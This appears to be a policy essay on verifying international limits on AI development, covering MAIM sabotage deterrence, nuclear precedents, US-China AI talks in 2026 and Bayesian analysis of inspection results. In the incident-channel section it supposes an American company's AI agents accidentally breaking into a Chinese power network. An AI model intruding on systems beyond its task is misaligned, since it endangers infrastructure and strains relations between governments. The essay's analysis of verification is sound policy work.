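A government may threaten sabotage as well as sanctions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers can already deter each other by threatening to wreck any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who made the claim about DeepSeek's chips, now works for Meta.

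Their ladder of possible actions starts with spying on a developer's messages and staff. The next steps are covert sabotage, such as stealing weights or making chips fail more often, and then open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants. The last two are physical attacks on those sites and threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so a saboteur might do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

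One proposal treats sabotage as a way to get inspections as well as a way to stop projects. A government that fears an attack has a reason to show that its data centres run ordinary services, and its rivals can use this to demand access. The proposal compares the arrangement to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, reading code on site and reporting only whether the project complied.

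In the model, a threat of sabotage raises *r*, the loss from refusing an inspection, because a state that refuses might now lose its data centre. The threat can also raise *s*, the loss from accepting, because an inspector's record of where the chips are and how they are powered and cooled is also what a saboteur needs. Suppose the threat raises *r* from 4 to 6, but the risk of giving a rival a list of targets raises *s* from 2 to 7. Honest states that would have accepted an inspection before the threat will now refuse.

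In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992. Neither side inspects the other, and each decides what to list, so the lists don't rule out hidden sites. But the exchange shows that rivals can disclose locations if each also promises not to attack what the other declares. An AI agreement could similarly protect declared data centres from sabotage and leave undeclared ones unprotected, which would give owners a reason to declare them.

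Hendrycks and colleagues argue that owners couldn't escape the threat by building data centres underground. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and be very difficult to expand. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. They also want governments to agree not to fortify large data centres, since even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival.

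This argument is a good one for the largest projects, but a hidden stockpile is likely to be much smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a smaller underground site is easier to cool. A threat against conspicuous projects therefore gives an owner a reason to build less visible ones, or to spread the chips across sites too small to attract attention. Either choice slows training, which matters a great deal in a race against other covert projects but less if everyone else is keeping to an agreement.

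Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that rivals would know what to sabotage. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips and data centres are poor indicators of how close a project is to a breakthrough. A government might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, and the spying needed to avoid these mistakes could itself cause a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about spying, and think a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That may be true of companies, but a military programme could ban phones and keep its computers off the internet.

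David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the trigger for sabotage is too vague. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over improving AI. Abecassis argues that outsiders would struggle to recognise when this had begun and might have little time to respond. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND object in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that MAIM threatens a preventive attack on something a rival is still building, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. A state that expects a preventive attack has an incentive to strike first or hide its work.

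An intelligence agency that finds a rival's secret data centre might also sabotage it instead of exposing it. Announcing the discovery would let the owner move the chips and look for the leak, while quietly corrupting its training runs for a year might do more harm to the project. A government with this option has less reason to tell an inspectorate what it knows, and if it stays silent, other governments will go on believing that the agreement is working.

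Attacks on nuclear programmes give some evidence about which effect is stronger. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argues that Iraq had not yet organised a serious weapons programme around the reactor, and that the attack led Saddam to start a larger, secret one. The calutrons that Kay's team photographed ten years later came from that programme. Syria is a better case for sabotage. After Israel destroyed a secret reactor there in 2007, Syria cleared the site and is not known to have built another.

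Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, where air strikes would do the least damage. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, a few days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew about it. Western officials believed Iran had realised its secret was out. The discovery of the site forced this disclosure, while the threat of attack had been part of the reason Iran built the plant inside a mountain.

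The United States bombed Fordow and two other Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, damaging them. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Before the attacks, the agency's inspectors had been able to count Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, and the agency estimated the stockpile at about 440 kg. In the months after the attacks, inspectors couldn't verify where it was.

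These cases are few, and each country had other reasons for what it did. They suggest that threats work best when a project needs one large, fragile building and its owner can't easily start again. Chips are more like the uranium than the reactor, because an owner who expects an attack can move them by lorry.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

Neither the United States nor China has formally asked the other for inspections, so neither has yet had to accept or refuse them. Their officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, and began a new series in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

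After the two presidents met in Washington later that month, each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both. Each account announces the dialogue, to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the incident channel, neither of which involves verification. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it AI.

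In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Comparing test methods could be a useful first step, since governments that agree on how to measure a dangerous ability could later agree to limit it. But they can compare methods without showing each other their models.

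Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent made public their agreement there to keep humans involved in military decisions when he described it to CNBC. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Verifying the more specific American version would require inspecting military command systems, which hold more valuable secrets than almost any data centre.

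聯合新聞網 reported beforehand that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs will take up much of the agenda, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

China's official objections concern who makes the rules and who gets the technology. In September, its foreign ministry said that the United Nations should be at the centre of a fair system of AI governance, and that China was ready to continue talking to the United States (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). When a journalist asked in November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning answered that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles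 (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service, 2026).

Xi has made the same case to developing countries. In July he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and offered help to countries with less of it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). From this point of view, an agreement that capped each country's chips at current levels would make an American lead permanent. American export controls have already reduced the chips China can buy, and accepting a cap too would look like accepting those controls.

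China also has reason to distrust verification equipment. Washington regards location checks on chips as a basic precaution, but Beijing sees them as foreign devices inside its computers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, citing calls by American legislators for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had hidden controls.

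The weaker side in an arms competition often has more to lose from openness. China has long declined to join nuclear arms reduction talks with the United States and Russia, saying their arsenals are far larger than its own. It suspended separate arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. If China has fewer chips than its rivals believe, an accurate count would remove some of the uncertainty that benefits it. If it has more because of smuggling, the count could help American prosecutors find the suppliers.

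American objections start from the country's lead in AI. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and wouldn't allow anything to stifle it, though he also called for care in managing its bad elements. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says are already being used in cyberattacks. If he is right about the lead, a cap that held back both sides equally would weaken that defence.

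Inspections would also show a rival how the leading companies work. Allegations of Chinese spying connected with Nvidia's former chief executive, which China's foreign ministry has called groundless, have heightened this worry. An official who proposed letting Chinese inspectors into America's best laboratories would have a hard time in Congress, however well the inspectors' instruments protected secrets.

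War on the Rocks considers a more modest agreement, in which each side would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them but would not have to stop them. A country that is behind might welcome the warning, but one that expects its lead to become permanent would lose some of its advantage by giving it. Such an agreement is most plausible while neither side is sure that a lead will last. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, notes that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. But Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

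In the model's terms, either government would currently lose almost nothing by refusing inspection, so a refusal would not show whether it had hidden chips. Either could try to penalize refusal with trade measures, but both already use these in other disputes. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. A government that faced new tariffs after refusing an inspection could plausibly present them as another round of the trade war, and its trading partners might agree.

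The incident channel may be the first test of whether either government will volunteer something it would rather keep secret. Neither text defines an incident, and one investor quoted by The Straits Times asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power network by accident. A quick report could keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack, but it would also reveal what the agents can do and which flaws they used. If nobody outside the company knew about the model behind the agents, the report would be the first evidence of it.

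## What does it prove when nothing is found?

If a government accepts inspections and the inspectors find nothing, its rivals have to decide how much less worried to be. That depends on how likely they thought a covert project was beforehand, how often the inspectors would find one if it existed, and how often the inspectors flag an honest state by mistake.

Bayes' rule combines these three numbers. It adds up the probabilities of all the ways the result could have come about, then gives the share that involves a covert project.

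In an invented example, a rival puts the chance that a state has a covert project at 20%, and a check catches 70% of covert projects but also flags 5% of honest states. Out of 1,000 such states, 200 would have a covert project and 800 would not. The check would flag 140 of the 200 and 40 of the 800, so a flagged state has about a 78% chance of hiding a project. The other 820 states would pass, including 60 with covert projects, so a state that passes still has about a 7% chance of hiding one.

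As a formula, with *p* for the prior chance, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

P(covert project, given a clean result) = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

P(covert project, given a flag) = *pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Even if the check raised no false alarms, a state with a clean result would still have a 7% chance of having a hidden project, hardly an improvement. Halving the share of hidden projects that the check misses, from 30% to 15%, would cut that chance to about 4%. False alarms matter far more when the check flags a state. If it flagged 20% of honest states instead of 5%, a flagged state would be slightly more likely to be honest than not.

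The same report can also leave two governments far apart if they started with different suspicions:

| Chance of a covert project beforehand | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 22% |
| 20% | 7% | 78% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |

Nobody has data for the first column, so a government's estimate would probably rest on arguments about motives, like those between two readers of the Plan A scenario. One thought that governments frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal would not want a covert project. The other answered that each government would still gain power from an AI better than the deal allowed, and that more fear would only lead them to agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that.

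### False alarms add up

If an AI inspectorate ran an independent check every month with a 5% false-alarm rate, the most the IAEA usually accepts when it checks nuclear accounts, an honest state would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in the first year and would almost certainly have one within ten. To keep the ten-year chance at 5%, the monthly rate would have to be about 0.04%, and the check would then miss more real projects.

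Honest behaviour can look suspicious in many ways. Baker and colleagues give the example of a big AI company that says it used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations, which is odd but possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods for finding underground sites may not be able to tell a data centre from any other underground construction.

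Chip records would give cause for suspicion from the first day. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips made so far can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect that most of the rest could be traced too, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound holds only if the known owners still have their chips, and Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed found a gap of about 50,000 chips at a company whose purchases were on record. The million unaccounted-for chips could also be the result of incomplete records.

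A second check can't easily clear a state that has been flagged. In the example, a flag raises the chance of a covert project to 78%. Suppose inspectors then run an independent check that catches half of all projects and has the same false-alarm rate as the first. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 65%. Iraq was in roughly this position in early 2003, when months of clean inspections could not outweigh the old suspicions.

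### When one deception defeats both checks

Suppose the state passed the first check, so the chance is now 7%. If it also passes the second, the chance falls to about 4%. This assumes that a project that escaped the first check is no more likely than any other to escape the second, but in practice the projects that survive a check are the well-hidden ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100s. A state that ran a data centre on such a reactor would need no grid connection, so neither electricity records nor satellite images of power lines would reveal it. An inspectorate that found nothing in either should therefore count the two results as one piece of evidence.

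The table shows how the benefit of the second check depends on how many of the projects missed by the first it would catch.

| Share of missed projects that the second check catches | Chance of a covert project after two clean results |
|---|---|
| 50% (independent checks) | 4.0% |
| 25% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 7.0% |
| 0% | 7.7% |

In the last row, passing the second check raises suspicion of the state slightly above the 7.3% it started with. The check never catches a well-hidden project but sometimes flags honest states, so hiders pass it more reliably than honest states do.

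Adding checks doesn't solve this if some projects can evade all of them. Suppose a tenth of covert projects can, and inspectors would eventually find all the others and clear every honest state. In the example, 20 of the 1,000 states would still have undiscovered projects and 800 would be honest, so the chance that a state where nothing is found has a covert project could never fall below 2.4%.

A verifier therefore gains most from checks that fail for different reasons. A naval reactor hides a site from the electricity company but not from the people who run the reactor, which is a good reason to combine technical monitoring with informants and spies. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the smallest site a verifier could expect to find depends on what intelligence agencies can do when they combine every method, and that this is hard to estimate from public information.

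### Finding it in time

Arms controllers have never expected to catch every violation. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. The IAEA has numerical standards for both size and timing. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly enough for a first bomb. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent fuel. The agency therefore aims to detect a diversion within about one month for metal and three months for spent fuel.

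An AI agreement would need similar figures for the number of hidden chips that matters and for how long they would take to produce something dangerous. A single training run on 500,000 H100-equivalents could finish in about a month, but a project that has to do its own research would need much longer. The AI Futures Project estimates, in its notes on further research for *Plan A*, that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would go about six times more slowly with a tenth of the compute (80% confidence interval: 3.5 to 8 times). Most of the uncertainty is about how fast software is improving now.

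Plan A's covert project has about one-thirtieth of a leading lab's compute. If the same relationship holds at that size, the project would take about 14 years (range roughly 6 to 22) to do one year of the lab's work. It would take about 30 years if speed were strictly proportional to compute.

The next table compares these times with the chance of discovery. In this illustration, rivals need three months to respond after finding a project, so they have to find it at least three months before it finishes.

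| Time the project needs | Found in time, at a 1% monthly chance | Found in time, at a 5% monthly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 9% | 37% |
| 6.4 years | 52% | 98% |
| 14 years | 81% | over 99.9% |

Like the earlier monthly figures, these overstate the verifier's chances because they treat each month as an independent chance of detection. Even with that favorable assumption, the verifier would need too much time to respond to stop a month-long run once it had started, so it would have to find the chips before anyone switched them on.

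The agreement also has to last long enough. If it collapses after five years, a covert project that needed ten becomes legal and has a five-year head start. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

One way to find out how much time a covert project needs is to run an official one. A MIRI researcher describes a closely supervised "shadow" project that would have only as many chips as inspectors think a cheat could have, so its progress would show roughly how far a cheat might have got. The researcher is undecided about the idea. The shadow project would do the dangerous research that the agreement exists to stop, and its results could leak.

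### How confident can Plan A's authors be?

Plan A's supporters make the strongest case for trusting a search that finds nothing. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview about the plan, report that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with legal projects. In a discussion reproduced in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, members of the AI Futures Project add that, even if its site were never found, a covert project would struggle to use the expert-level AI models that are legally available, because monitors would notice it asking them for help with AI research. Some readers are also optimistic about spying. One put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, though he was describing a stricter agreement under which both countries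 had already dismantled their chip industries.

The 99% figure describes where chips are today, and it is the part of the case that researchers can best check against sales records and satellite images. It doesn't show that anyone would find the remaining 1%, which would be 2 million H100-equivalents under Plan A. The claim that a covert project would fall behind depends on the team's model of research speed, and the 70% is a reader's guess.

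The team also has to assume that nobody discovers a way to build powerful AI with far less computing. When a reader in the same discussion asked about an architecture that imitates the brain, the reply was that such sudden breakthroughs have been rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. But that evidence comes from research by humans. Plan A's world also has huge numbers of AI models as capable as top human experts, so the argument holds there only if the restrictions on using them for AI research are effective.

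MIRI's team is among the researchers who are less sure. It is generally optimistic about verification, but when asked how many chips would escape, it answers "Nobody knows". The answer's author guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. Plan A's range for China alone is about 200,000 to 2.8 million, so the two overlap only between about 200,000 and 500,000, though they concern different agreements and dates. Known smuggling cases can't settle the question either, since Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* describes the total from public allegations as neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true figure.

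Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan depends on unfinished equipment. He points out that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule, yet the scenario reaches near-complete accounting of the world's AI computing in about three years. The team's confidence that no covert project exists by 2040 relies partly on lie detectors and AI auditors that protect secrets, and neither technology is ready. A check that doesn't exist yet has no measured detection rate, so nobody can say how much a clean result from it would be worth.

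### Who decides what a signal means?

Other critics accept the monitoring tools but worry about how people will interpret the results. Algorism, a site that promotes a code of conduct for people and AI systems, published an essay on this problem, drafted with the help of several AI systems. It argues that someone must still decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. According to the essay, the monitoring works in the hypothetical failures described in an appendix to Plan A, but officials explain the alarms away.

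Suppose officials dismiss 40% of all alarms. In the original example, 56 of the 140 flagged hiders would then join the 60 that the check missed. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a state with a clean record has a covert project would rise from 7% to 13%. Outsiders who saw only the official verdict could not tell that this had happened. The essay's remedy is for officials to commit in advance to telling the truth even when it hurts them and to repairing their mistakes. Good officials would help, but a promise of honesty would do little to reassure a government that doubts its rival's honesty, and that government would do better to insist on seeing the raw evidence.

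The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks what happens when the two governments disagree about that evidence. Under Plan A, each country would place some of its newest data centres where the other could destroy them, so that neither could gain by breaking the deal. This arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction. The essay compares it with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar stations can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other has them. For AI, the warning would come from a panel of experts known for disagreeing with each other. The plan has no procedure for settling such disputes other than bargaining and threats between the leaders. The Plan A team replied that they had debated how much structure to specify, would welcome a better proposal, and thought that even their loose arrangement would be better than no deal.

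Friedman thinks a false alarm could set off the destruction, because each side might want to act before it lost its own data centres. The earlier example supports his concern, since 78% of the flagged states are honest if only 2% of all states cheat. MIRI expects frightened governments to demand that a suspected state prove its innocence to their satisfaction or lose its AI infrastructure. Many honest states would find proving their innocence impossible, as Iraq did.

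Friedman would start with narrower obligations, limited inspections and third parties to settle disputes. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk shows how long such disputes can take even when the facts are plain. American satellites spotted it in 1983, deep inside Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow an early-warning radar. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The two countries had a standing commission to handle such disputes, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. The United States lost little by waiting because the radar was still unfinished, whereas a covert AI project could keep computing throughout a dispute.
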